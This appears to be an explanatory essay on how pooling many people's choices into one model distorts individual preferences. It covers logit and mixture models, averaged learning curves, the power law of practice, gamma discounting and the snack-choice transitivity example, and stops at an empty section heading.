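# Averaging many people's choices into one model, and what this loses about individuals

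## What a choice probability says about a person and about a population

Researchers who study choice often have only a few decisions from each of many people. They commonly combine all the choices and fit one probabilistic model with one set of parameters, as if a single, somewhat random person had made every choice. The result is called a pooled model. Psychologists fit pooled models to learning experiments, economists to purchases and gambles, transport planners to commuting trips, and developers of language models to people's ratings of answers. The people who made the choices differ from one another, and how much harm it does to ignore this depends on how they differ and what the model is for.

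A choice probability is the chance that a given person picks an option from a given set, while a choice share is the fraction of a population that picks that option from the same set. The two are easy to confuse because both lie between 0 and 1 and the same formulas produce them.

### Two populations behind one share

Suppose that 60% of a population chooses option A over option B. The economist Shuhua Si points out in *Is Complexity the Problem* (2026) that at least two very different populations would produce this share. In a uniform population, every person chooses A with probability 0.6, so the only variation is within-person randomness, meaning that the same person may choose differently when the choice is repeated. In a divided population, 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, so the only variation is heterogeneity, meaning stable differences between people in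 what they prefer or how they choose. Most real populations presumably have both.

One choice per person cannot distinguish the two populations, because a person picked at random from either has a 0.6 chance of choosing A. Asking a million people instead of a thousand only makes the 60% estimate more precise. This is a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the quantity we want to know.

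A second choice from each person does separate them, as long as the person's two choices are independent:

| Two choices by the same person | Uniform population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 36% | 60% |
| One of each | 48% | 0% |
| B both times | 16% | 40% |

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) reason the same way about coins of unknown bias in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. If every coin is flipped twice, and about a quarter land heads twice, a quarter tails twice, and the rest one of each, then nearly all the coins must be nearly fair, because a substantial spread in the biases would have produced more double heads and double tails. Similarly, a person who picks A with probability p picks it twice with probability p², so the fraction of people who pick A twice is the average of p². That average exceeds the square of the average p by the variance of p across people.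 The variance is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 in the uniform population and 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 in the divided one, which is the largest variance possible with an average of 0.6.

Tian and colleagues show that t choices per person carry information only about the first t moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to the t-th power. One choice per person therefore gives only the mean, which is the share of people choosing the option, and a second choice adds the variance. Two-choice data cannot distinguish a population split into two camps from one with a smooth spread of probabilities if their means and variances are the same.

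Asking a person to choose repeatedly also creates a problem, because the calculation treats their choices as independent draws from a fixed probability. The psychologist Trisha van Zandt, in a contribution to Farrell and Lewandowsky's chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, objects that experimental data don't fit this assumption, because people learn during the session, earlier trials affect later ones, and attention lapses. Someone who remembers picking A, and picks it again to be consistent, will look like someone with a firm preference. Si notes that researchers can rarely watch each person decide many times over every pair of options, which is the main reason they pool choices across people.

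### Random utility and the logit formula

Most pooled models of choice descend from work about one person. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* started from the fact that an observer who repeatedly compares the same two weights, or the same two samples of handwriting, does not always give the same verdict. Thurstone proposed that the perceived excellence of a sample fluctuates from occasion to occasion, and that the observer prefers whichever sample seems better at that moment. Extending the law to a group, in which each judge compares each pair only once, required a further assumption. Thurstone thought it safe for practical purposes unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements", as the divided population above is.

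Economists kept the mathematics but mostly moved the randomness from within a person to between people. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, the economist Daniel McFadden (1976) called two accounts of choice "formally equivalent". In one, a single subject draws a new utility function for each choice and then maximises it. In the other, an experimenter draws people at random from a population with differing but fixed utility functions, and offers each of them a single choice. The second account appeals to economists because everyone in it is consistent, which preserves the classical theory of the rational consumer. But the equivalence holds only if each person in the population chooses once. In his Nobel lecture, McFadden (2000) recalled that earlier economists working with a representative agent (an imagined individual whose choices reproduce those of a whole population) had attributed deviations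 from the theory to measurement error rather than to factors within or across individuals.

The general framework is the random utility model, in which the chooser takes the option of highest utility and utilities vary at random. The utility of option j has a systematic part and a random part,

$$U_j = V_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

and the probability of choosing j is the probability that U_j is larger than the utility of every other option. The model is silent on where the random part comes from. If each person carries the same ε from one choice to the next, the randomness is heterogeneity. If each person draws a new ε every time, it is within-person randomness. A mixture of both is possible too.

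To get numbers out, one has to pick a distribution for the random parts. If they are independent and follow a particular skewed bell curve, now usually called the extreme value distribution, the result is the logit model:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}}, \qquad \text{and for two options} \qquad P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}.$$

The odds between two options depend only on their utility difference. For pairs of options, the same formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of +1 gives 0.73, +3 gives 0.95, and −1 gives 0.27. The curve of probability against utility difference is S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends.

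Utility has no natural unit, so the logit model measures it relative to the size of its random part. A small estimated difference in utility between two options can therefore mean that people barely care which one they get, or that they care but choose erratically. In pooled data, it can also mean that they care a great deal but disagree.

### Averaging over types

If a population consists of several types of people, its choice share is a weighted average of the types' choice probabilities:

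$$s(A) = \sum_t \pi_t \, p_t(A),$$

where π_t is the fraction of the population that belongs to type t, and p_t(A) is the probability that a person of type t chooses A. This is a mixture. With a continuous range of tastes an integral replaces the sum, and when the individual probabilities are logit probabilities, McFadden and Train (2000) call the result a mixed logit model.

The uniform population is a mixture with one type, and the divided population is a mixture with two. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying Behavioral Types* that the formula can also describe a single person, with the "types" standing for states that person may be in at different times. They also ask when the shares in a single choice set can reveal the weights π_t if the analyst knows only which types could ever choose which options (vegans, for example, never choose the steak). This requires that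 each type can be matched with a different option that it might choose, so a choice between two options can never reveal the weights of three types. Choices on several occasions can reveal more, and under further conditions they identify both the weights and each type's choice probabilities.

The S-shape of the logit curve determines how a pooled logit model represents a mixed population. Suppose half the people have a utility difference of +3 in favour of A, and the other half have a difference of −1. The first half choose A with probability 0.95 and the second half with probability 0.27, so A's share is about 0.61. The average utility difference is +1, for which the logit formula gives 0.73 rather than 0.61.

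The gap of twelve percentage points arises because the average of a curved function is generally not the function's value at the average, and not because of sampling error. For curves that bend in only one direction, this is known as Jensen's inequality. Here the people at +3 are on the flat top of the S, so their strong liking for A raises the average utility difference a lot but hardly raises their probability of choosing A, which is already close to 1. The two calculations would agree if the curve were a straight line. Spreading people out symmetrically around a given average on the logit curve always moves the share towards one half.

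A researcher who sees only the share of 0.61 would work backwards through the formula and report a utility difference of 0.45. Nobody in the population has that difference, and it is less than half the average difference. The pooled model misrepresents disagreement between people as a weak preference that they all share.

McFadden gives a version of this in which the distortion is visible in the formula itself. If both tastes and the remaining random parts follow normal distributions, the share of A is

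$$s(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{average utility difference}}{\sqrt{\text{noise variance} + \text{taste variance}}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and both variances refer to the difference between the two options. The two variances enter only as a sum. With an average difference of 1 and a noise variance of 1, a population without any differences in taste chooses A 84% of the time. Add a taste variance of 3 and the share falls to 69%, exactly as if everyone had the same taste and had become twice as erratic. The taste variance also depends on the pair. It is large when the options differ in attributes about which people disagree, and small when they are near-copies, so a pooled model with one fixed noise level will be wrong by different amounts for different pairs.

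### Explaining, predicting and deciding

Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. A psychologist may use it to explain how people choose, a transport planner to predict how many will take the train, and a government to decide which option people should get. An average can work for one of these purposes and fail for another, as the population with differences of +3 and −1 shows.

If the price of A rises enough to lower everyone's utility difference by 1, the two halves of the population move to +2 and −2, and A's share drops from 0.61 to 0.50. A pooled logit model fits both shares exactly with a utility difference of 0.45 before the rise and 0 after it. But it explains the choices poorly, because it puts the effect of the price rise at 0.45 when the true effect on every person was 1, and it implies that everyone was wavering when half the population was almost certain to choose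 A. It still predicts well for a second price rise of the same size, where the forecast and true shares are both 0.39. The two first differ at the third rise, when the forecast is 0.29 and the true share is 0.26.

An accurate forecast of a population's choices is weak evidence that the model behind it describes individuals correctly. In the early 1970s, McFadden's team surveyed commuters around San Francisco and used logit models to forecast the use of BART, a rail system that had not yet opened. The team predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of work trips. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%, while the official forecast had been about 15%. Yet McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus. These mistakes about behaviour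 did not necessarily come from ignoring differences between people.

Deciding for people is the most demanding use of a choice model. Suppose a planner considers withdrawing B at the original prices, and that the random part of utility is mere error, so only the systematic part counts towards welfare. The pooled model describes people who all mildly prefer A, by 0.45, and who pick B by mistake 39% of the time. If that were right, each person would gain about 0.18 units of utility on average from withdrawing B. But the people at +3 actually gain about 0.14, because they almost never picked B, and the people at −1 lose about 0.73, because they prefer B and usually picked it. The average effect is a loss of about 0.29, so the pooled model gets the sign of the welfare effect wrong even though it reproduces the share exactly.

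If the random part reflects real, passing tastes, withdrawing B is a loss on either calculation, but the pooled model underestimates the loss, at 0.49 units instead of 0.68. It also doesn't show that nearly all of the loss falls on one half of the population. The planner could still reasonably withdraw B, for instance because stocking it is expensive, but with the pooled model they would weigh that expense against too small a loss.

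### Why not fit everyone separately?

Pooling hides real differences between people. Fitting a separate model to each person can reveal them, but this works well only with many choices per person. Hundreds are enough, while five, which is closer to what most datasets contain, are too few. In the uniform population, everybody chooses A with probability 0.6. If we record five choices from each person, the observed frequencies can only be multiples of 0.2, and their typical error is about 0.22. Around 9% of people will choose the same option all five times, mostly A, and separate fits will show them as perfectly consistent even though their choice probabilities are the same as everyone else's.

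*Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications* (2024) gives the error in estimating how choice probabilities are spread across a population from each person's observed frequency. One part of the error shrinks as the number of people grows. Adding people does not reduce the other part, which shrinks only with the square root of the number of choices per person, so halving it takes four times as many choices from everyone.

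A pooled model has plenty of data but ignores the differences between people, and fitting a separate model to each person leaves very little data for each one. Partial pooling is the usual compromise. It estimates a person's parameters by combining that person's data with the distribution in the population. The coins of Tian and colleagues show why this can work. A coin that lands heads on both of its two flips has an observed frequency of 1, but if almost all the other coins in the batch have turned out to be fair, the sensible estimate of its probability of heads is close to one half.

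## Learning curves and discount rates that no individual has

Experimental psychologists were already arguing in the 1950s about averaged learning curves, which plot performance against practice. A single animal's record is usually jagged, so researchers averaged the records of a group, got a smooth rising curve, and took it to describe how each animal learns. The psychologist Murray Sidman objected in *A Note on Functional Relations Obtained from Group Data* (1952) that the average can have a different mathematical form from every curve that went into it. Keith Hayes went further in *The Backward Curve* (1953), calling ordinary group curves "quite irrelevant to basic problems of learning theory" (quoted in Smith and Ell's *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, 2015). William Estes agreed in *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data* (1956) that infinitely many sets of individual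 curves could produce the same average, but thought researchers could still use the average if they first worked out what their theory of the individual implied for it.

### Sudden learners and a gradual average

Suppose that each learner goes from always being wrong to always being right in a single trial, and that anyone who hasn't yet learned has a one-in-ten chance of doing so on the next trial. Then 10% of the group has learned after one trial, 19% after two, 27% after three, and a fraction 1 − 0.9^t after t trials. The group curve shows the share of learners who have made the jump so far, so it rises smoothly towards 100% even though each learner's accuracy is always either 0 or 100%.

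A second group of identical learners improves gradually. Each trial closes a tenth of the gap between a learner's present performance and perfection, the kind of rule that standard theories of conditioning use. Their curve also goes 10%, 19%, 27%. Between the start and end of learning, members of the first group differ in performance while members of the second all perform equally well, but the group averages alone don't show this difference.

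Less idealized assumptions give much the same result. Smith and Ell simulated 50 learners who each jumped from about 50% to nearly 100% correct, at widely scattered points over 100 blocks of six trials. Their average accuracy rose gradually from the first block to the last.

The order of each learner's responses distinguishes the two groups. Suppes and Ginsberg, in *A fundamental property of all-or-none models*, derived a test from the fact that a sudden learner is guessing until the jump. Up to the last error, a sudden learner's responses should resemble tosses of a coin with a fixed bias, whereas a gradual learner's should already be improving. Hayes's remedy was the backward learning curve. The researcher finds the point at which each learner first reaches some standard of performance, aligns the learners there, and averages backwards.

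### What individual records look like

Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam revived the argument in *The Learning Curve* (2004). They re-examined the records of individual animals in several standard tasks, including pigeons learning to peck a lit key, rabbits learning to blink at a signal, and mice learning the way to a hidden platform in a pool. An animal's performance typically changed little for a while, then rose abruptly, often in what looked like one step, to about the level of a trained animal. They concluded that the gradual curve in these tasks was an artefact of averaging. They recommended measuring how long each animal takes to start responding, because the slope of the group curve is a poor measure of how fast any animal learns.

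Pamir, Szyszka and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning*, analysed 3,298 bees trained to extend their mouthparts at a signal, usually a smell, that preceded sugar water. The group's learning curve combined the proportion of bees that learned at all, how soon the learners first responded, and how reliably they responded afterwards. Learners usually started early and then kept responding. So a curve that levels off at 60% mostly reflects the proportion of bees that learned, and few individual bees have a response probability near 60%.

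Averaging across a group can also affect conclusions about memory. Groups of bees trained several times remember better the next day than groups trained once, and researchers had taken this to mean that more training produces a stronger memory. But Pamir and colleagues found that, among individual bees that had learned, memory after 24 hours could be as good after one trial as after several.

People who have to discover a rule also improve suddenly. In two experiments that Smith and Ell reanalysed, participants sorted striped patterns or speckled rectangles into two categories. On backward curves, their accuracy rose from about 55% to about 96%, and nearly all of the change came between two consecutive blocks of six trials. Backward curves can exaggerate such a jump, because lining people up at their first good run tends to put unlucky blocks before it and lucky ones after it. Smith and Ell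 simulated 676 combinations of ability before and after a jump and found almost no distortion at the levels people actually reached. But every simulated learner either changed suddenly or didn't change, so this check alone doesn't rule out gradual learning. The better evidence against gradual learning is that several leading models of it failed to reproduce the human jump.

Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, reached a different conclusion about rats. A 30-second light or sound preceded each food pellet, and Harris counted how often the rats checked the food tray during the signal, over 360 trials in 18 days. The group average followed an exponential curve almost perfectly. Harris then fitted each of 22 rats separately with a curve flexible enough to describe either a gradual rise or a step. The rats took 129 trials on average to go from 10% to 90% of their final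 response rate, with a range of 7 to 357. Harris also cites Kehoe and colleagues (2008), who found that individual rabbits' eyelid responses grew continuously during training.

Harris's most useful result is that averaging records aligned at their most abrupt changes can make gradual learners look sudden, the reverse of the distortion that ordinary averaging can cause. Harris found these change points with an algorithm from Gallistel and colleagues. When Harris aligned the rats' records there, the average showed a sharp step. But simulated rats that learned gradually, with realistic noise added, produced nearly the same step. The algorithm tends to pick places where a low count happens to come just before a high one, so aligning 22 records there produces a step in the average even when learning was gradual.

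A model that estimates when each person starts learning and how fast they learn does not require choosing an alignment point. *Revisiting Hebb* (Musfeld and Oberauer, 2026) applied such a model to repetition learning, in which people recall many lists without being told that one of them is repeated. About 300 people saw an array of six coloured squares 30 times among other arrays, and about 300 others saw a sequence of nine consonants 20 times among other sequences. In both experiments, average recall of the repeated material rose steadily. But the model, which uses partial pooling and allows for people who never learn, showed that some people never learned the repeated material, and that those who did typically started late and then improved faster than the average curve suggests. This counts against the standard view that each repetition adds a little to everyone's memory, though it does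 not show that people learned in one trial.

Part of the disagreement may be about what researchers count as learning. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) describe mice that had to lick for water at one tone and hold back at another. On ordinary trials the mice improved slowly and at very different speeds. On occasional trials without water, the same mice told the tones apart much earlier and at similar points in training. Moore and Kuchibhotla infer that animals acquire the knowledge quickly but take longer to act on it consistently, perhaps because they are thirsty or still exploring. On this view, a gradual curve for one animal can accurately record its behaviour but mislead researchers about when it worked out the task.

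Averaging within a single animal can also hide a jump. Researchers often report one score per session or per fixed block of trials, which blurs any change inside the block. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* used a finer analysis of 20 rodents and found that most transitions happened within 10 to 20 trials, and a few within close to one trial. Most were faster than the transitions in Harris's rats but slower than a true step, so one shape seems unlikely to describe all learning.

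### Which curves keep their shape

Estes classified mathematical functions by how averaging affects them, and a straight line keeps its form. Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, give the example of a classic memory task in which people decide whether an item is among those they are holding in mind. The time a person needs increases linearly with the number of items. If person i takes a_i + b_i M seconds for M items, the group's average time is also a straight line in M, and its intercept and slope are the averages of the individual intercepts and slopes. The same holds for any function in which a person's parameters only multiply quantities that are the same for everyone, such as M, M² or the logarithm of M.

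Some functions keep their form when averaged, but the average curve's parameters don't equal the averages of the individual parameters. Suppose two people's scores follow log(bt), with b equal to 1 for one person and 4 for the other. Their average score follows log(2t), so b is 2 for the average curve, while the average of their b values is 2.5.

Averaging exponential curves changes their form, because the parameter that differs between people is in the exponent. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) shows that power functions change too, and tend to average to a function of the logarithm of time raised to a power. But Erdfelder and colleagues note that in simulations averaging does little harm when the model is simple and people differ only slightly. It can even work better than fitting each person separately when there is little data per person.

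The exponential case has an exact solution, which turns out to apply to impatience as well as learning. Let a learner's chance of error after t sessions be e^(−rt), where r is that person's learning rate. Each learner then removes the same proportion of their remaining errors in every session. Suppose that r varies across people according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with shape k and scale θ. Its density is

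$$f(r) = \frac{r^{k-1} e^{-r/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k},$$

where Γ(k) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average error curve is

$$A(t) = \int_0^\infty e^{-rt} f(r)\,dr = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^\infty r^{k-1} e^{-r(t+1/\theta)}\,dr.$$

The last integral equals Γ(k) divided by (t + 1/θ)^k, so

$$A(t) = \frac{1}{\theta^k\,(t+1/\theta)^k} = (1+\theta t)^{-k}.$$

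This is a power function, and when k = 1 it is the hyperbola 1/(1 + θt). Its proportional rate of decline is kθ/(1 + θt), which starts at the average learning rate kθ and falls towards zero. The rate falls even though each person's rate stays constant, because fast learners soon make few errors and the remaining errors come increasingly from slow learners.

The difference can be large. If k = 1 and the average rate is 0.1 per session, a person with exactly that rate makes errors 37% of the time after 10 sessions and 0.7% of the time after 50. The group averages are higher, at 50% and 17%, because of the same averaging inequality.

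Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, point out that an average of exponential curves is itself exactly exponential only if everyone has the same rate. They also show that only a gamma distribution of rates gives exactly this power function. So if we already knew that every individual curve was exponential, a perfectly measured average would in principle reveal the whole distribution of rates. In practice, the average hardly narrows down the distribution. Murre and Chessa found that a uniform distribution starting at zero and half of a bell curve, despite their very different shapes, both produce averages that soon become nearly indistinguishable from the same hyperbola.

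### The law of practice

This mathematics applies to the power law of practice, one of the best-known regularities in psychology. For decades, researchers held that as people repeat a task, their response time falls as a power of the number of repetitions. A power function implies that learning slows even relative to how much is left to learn, and theorists built models of skill to explain this. If each person's response time instead falls exponentially, there may be no such relative slowing for the models to explain.

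Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort tested this in *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), using 7,910 practice series from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential fitted better than the power function in every unaveraged data set, and averaging made the power function fit relatively better. In Murre and Chessa's simulations, a power function usually fitted the average of noise-free exponential curves better than an exponential did when learning rates varied widely and there were more than a few learners. The same thing can happen with one person's data, when a score averages over easy and difficult items that the person learns at different rates.

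The exponential has since needed revision. *Refining the Law of Practice*, which estimates individual curves with partial pooling, supports a delayed exponential in a clear majority of its tasks, meaning that improvement starts slowly before the exponential part takes over. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 individual curves of 500 measurements each from four cognitive tasks. A chain of separate power curves described individuals better than a single one, even after a penalty for the extra complexity, as would be expected if people sometimes switch to a new method. Which formula is right for individuals remains open, but the smooth power law owes at least some of its success to averaging.

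### Many discount rates in one average

The same exponential can describe impatience. Economists discount a future benefit by multiplying it by a weight that falls with the delay. A person with a constant discount rate r gives a benefit t years away the weight e^(−rt), so at a rate of 5%, a benefit of 100 in one year is worth about 95 today. Constant-rate discounting is attractive because it is time-consistent. Someone who would rather have 103 in 51 years than 100 in 50 years will still prefer to wait for the 103 when the 50 years are up.

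Take a population in which half the people discount at 1% a year and the other half at 10%. Averaging their weights gives:

| Delay in years | Weight at 1% | Weight at 10% | Average weight | Effective rate at that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 3.6% |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 1.9% |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.0% |

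The effective rate is how fast the average weight falls at a given delay. It starts at the average of the two rates and drops almost to the lower one after 50 years, because by then the impatient half gives the future so little weight that it barely affects the average. Similarly, fast learners soon make few errors, so the group's later errors come mostly from slow learners.

Averaging people's discount weights can give a very different present value from averaging their discount rates. A benefit of 1,000 in 50 years is worth 307 today if the weights are averaged, but only 64 if it is discounted at the average rate of 5.5%.

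Martin Weitzman applied the gamma formula to climate policy in *Gamma Discounting* (2001). He asked economists what rate governments should use to discount the costs and benefits of projects to counter climate change, and received 2,160 answers. They averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3%, and a gamma distribution described their spread well. The formula then gives an effective rate of 4% for the near future, 1.9% after 50 years, 1.2% after 100 and 0.7% after 200. Weitzman suggested that governments use roughly 4% for the first five years and lower the rate in stages until it reaches zero after 300 years. The survey asked each respondent for a single rate, so hardly any of them would have recommended such a schedule.

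The economist Christian Gollier noticed in 2004 that averaging the future values of a sum invested today gives the opposite result from averaging the present values of a future benefit, though the two calculations seem equivalent. If the return is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, an investment grows on average to about 75 times its original size in 50 years, which corresponds to a constant rate of 8.6%. Averaging the present values over the same period gives 2.4%. Gollier and Weitzman later agreed, in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010), that the long-run rate does decline towards its lowest possible value once people adjust their saving sensibly to the uncertainty. The argument needs this economic reasoning about saving because averaging alone doesn't determine which quantity to average.

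Mark Freeman and Ben Groom argued in *Positively Gamma Discounting* (2015) that Weitzman's procedure suits differences in economists' ethical judgements better than differences in their forecasts. If the economists' answers are imperfect forecasts of one true rate, pooling many of them should leave much less uncertainty than their spread suggests, so the effective rate should decline more slowly. Weitzman's formula treats both kinds of difference the same way, although they call for different policies.

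### Consistent people, inconsistent groups

A declining effective rate can lead a planner who chooses for the whole population to reverse an earlier decision. Suppose the planner for the two equal groups must choose between a shared benefit of 100 in year 50 and one of 103 in year 51. Under today's average weights, the later benefit is worth 1.9% more, so the planner prefers to wait. When year 50 arrives, the planner averages everyone's weights again, starting from that date. The 103 is now a year away and worth 97.6, so the planner takes the 100.

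The reversal occurs even though nobody in the population has changed their mind. The impatient half, which never wanted to wait, has almost no influence on decisions about the distant future but regains its full influence as the date approaches. The planner could prevent the reversal by keeping the year 0 weights, but by year 50 each impatient person would then count for about a ninetieth as much as each patient one.

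Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv showed in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014) that if people with constant but different discount rates share one stream of consumption, adding up their utilities always produces present bias, meaning extra impatience about the immediate future. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) extends the result to other ways of combining preferences. Any method that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one person is time-inconsistent whenever discount rates differ. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because the group may then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

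Jackson and Yariv also had laboratory participants act as planners for groups of people with different discount rates. About three quarters of the planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Only about a third chose as if they were simply adding up utilities. The others also seemed to care about how the benefits were distributed, so the theorem about adding up utilities explains only part of the planners' behavior. Even so, an observer who saw only these decisions could easily have concluded that the group members lacked self-control.

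### Present bias within one person

Averaging can therefore produce a hyperbolic discount curve from people who are all perfectly consistent. But individuals may still be present-biased. Joel Myerson and Leonard Green, in *Discounting of Delayed Rewards* (1995), fitted curves to each person's choices separately and found that hyperbola-like functions described them better than exponentials, a result that differences between people can't explain.

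A hyperbolic curve from one person is still ambiguous, because the gamma calculation can also describe one person's uncertainty. Peter Sozou showed in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998) that someone who fears a promised reward may fall through, at a constant but unknown rate, should average over the possible rates. If their beliefs about the rate follow a gamma distribution with k = 1, they will have good reason to discount hyperbolically. They may also change their plans later without any failure of self-control, because a promise that has survived for years is probably safe.

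The most direct evidence comes from asking the same person about the same dates twice, once in advance and once when the first date arrives. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger did this in *Working over Time* (2015), with students who divided tedious computer tasks between two days. When the first day came, the students assigned about 9% less work to it than they had planned. A mixture of people with constant discount rates could not produce this drop, because each person would repeat their earlier choice and the average would not change. More than half of the students also chose to make their earlier plan more binding when this was free, though few would pay for it. A companion study that used the same method with money instead of work found very little inconsistency.

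Present bias in choices about money seems to be small. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined 220 estimates from 28 articles in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (2021). On average, people multiplied the value of anything delayed by roughly 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 would mean no present bias. Money may be a poor test, because people can spend it whenever they like or borrow against it, whereas tedious work is unpleasant when they do it.

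Individuals also differ in whether their choices are consistent over time. Yoram Halevy followed the same people over several weeks in *Time Consistency* (2015) and found that about half made time-consistent choices. Of those who did not, about half showed no present bias when they chose between dates in a single session, so their tastes or circumstances had presumably changed between sessions. A hyperbola fitted to pooled choices could come from any mix of these people. This matters to a government considering whether to lock up retirement savings until a certain age. The lock may help people who keep abandoning their own plans to save, but it makes consistent, impatient people save more than they ever wanted to.

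## Snack choices and the test of consistent preferences

Consistent people can also look inconsistent as a group when their choices don't involve waiting. In an experiment that John Clithero published in 2018, 31 people chose between snacks to eat at the end of the session. There were 17 snacks, and each person faced all 136 pairs once. Si calculated the choice shares, including these three:

| Choice | People | Share |
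|---|---|---|
| KitKat over M&M's | 26 of 31 | 0.84 |
| M&M's over fruit snacks | 18 of 31 | 0.58 |
| KitKat over fruit snacks | 19 of 31 | 0.61 |

A pooled logit model can't fit all three shares. To match the first two, it has to place KitKat 1.65 above M&M's on the utility scale, and M&M's 0.33 above fruit snacks. KitKat is then almost 2 above fruit snacks, so people should choose it over fruit snacks 88% of the time, but they chose it only 61% of the time.

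The problem extends beyond the logit formula. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For choice shares, researchers use probabilistic versions of this condition. These require at least that if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires that they choose A over C at least half the time.
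- Strong stochastic transitivity requires that they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of the other two shares.

The snack shares satisfy the weak condition, since 0.61 is more than a half, but fail the strong one, since 0.61 is less than 0.84. The strong condition holds in any model that places the options on one utility scale and makes the choice probability depend only on the positions of the two options being compared. So no such model can describe these shares as the choices of a single person.

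Some economists would conclude that certain pairs are harder to compare than others. Two chocolate snacks are easy to compare, while chocolate and fruit are not, so people may choose more erratically between KitKat and fruit snacks. Models of this kind divide the utility difference by the difficulty of the comparison:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{c_{AB}}\right),$$

where c_AB is the difficulty and F is an S-shaped curve. A large c pulls the probability towards one half even if the options differ a lot in value.

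The other explanation is that people have different tastes in snacks, in which case the 39% who took fruit snacks over KitKat got what they wanted. If the comparison is difficult instead, many of them made a mistake, and clearer information might help them choose better.

### Many populations behind the same shares

Si shows that people who never choose erratically could have produced the snack shares. Population X in the table below is Si's example, and populations Y and Z produce the same three shares.

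| Ranking, best to worst | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit | 58% | 55% | 42% |
| Fruit, KitKat, M&M's | 23% | 26% | 39% |
| Fruit, M&M's, KitKat | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| KitKat, fruit, M&M's | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| M&M's, KitKat, fruit | 0% | 3% | 16% |

In population X, 84% of people prefer KitKat to M&M's, which is everyone except the 16% in the third row. Only the 58% in the first row prefer M&M's to fruit snacks, and the 61% in the first and fourth rows prefer KitKat to fruit snacks. These shares violate strong stochastic transitivity because most of the people who like fruit snacks best also prefer KitKat to M&M's. These people raise KitKat's share against M&M's but lower it against fruit snacks.

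To get from X to Y, we remove one of the 31 people who rank the snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit, and one person who ranks them in the opposite order. We then add one person who ranks them fruit, KitKat, M&M's, and one who ranks them the opposite way. Two people with opposite rankings disagree about every pair of snacks, so together they add one choice to each side, and replacing them with two others who have opposite rankings leaves every share unchanged. Repeating the replacement until nobody has the ranking in the third row gives population Z.

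This is another failure of identification. The shares narrow the possibilities, since between 42% and 58% of the population must rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit third. But they don't determine what people would choose if offered all three snacks. M&M's would get 0% of choices in population X, 3% in Y and 16% in Z.

Observing choices from all three snacks would settle the matter, but with four or more options, even choices from every possible set may not be enough. Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that different distributions of preferences can produce identical choice shares. Suppose half of a population ranks four snacks KitKat, M&M's, fruit, Reese's, and the other half ranks them M&M's, KitKat, Reese's, fruit. In a second population, the two halves swap their rankings of fruit and Reese's. In both populations, KitKat and M&M's split the choices evenly whenever both are available,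 and if only one of them is available, everyone takes it. Fruit and Reese's split the choices evenly when they are the only two left. The populations differ in whether the people who like KitKat best prefer fruit or Reese's, which can't be determined from choice shares alone but could be from two choices by the same person.

Restricting which preferences people may have can make the distribution of preferences unique. Lin studies such restrictions for lotteries in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026). Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that the distribution is unique if everyone follows expected utility, meaning that they value a lottery by the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. Slightly changing the probabilities in a lottery offers people a small trade between prizes, and the shares of people who accept each possible trade determine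 how utilities are distributed across the population.

Lin proves that the distribution of preferences is also unique under disappointment aversion, a model with one extra parameter for how much people mind getting less than the lottery was worth to them. Under weighted expected utility, which gives some prizes more weight than their probabilities would, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. So a model can have few parameters and be close to expected utility, and still leave the distribution of preferences undetermined.

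For options such as snacks, one possible restriction is single-crossing, which Jose Apesteguia and colleagues used in 2017. It places the snacks in a row and assumes that people differ only in how strongly they lean towards one end. As that lean gets stronger, any two snacks swap places in the ranking at most once, with the one nearer that end moving ahead. If the row runs KitKat, M&M's, fruit, only population X fits the snack shares, but if KitKat is in the middle, only population Z fits. Either order gives a unique answer, but we can't tell from the shares which order is right.

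### Condorcet's cycle and the triangle inequalities

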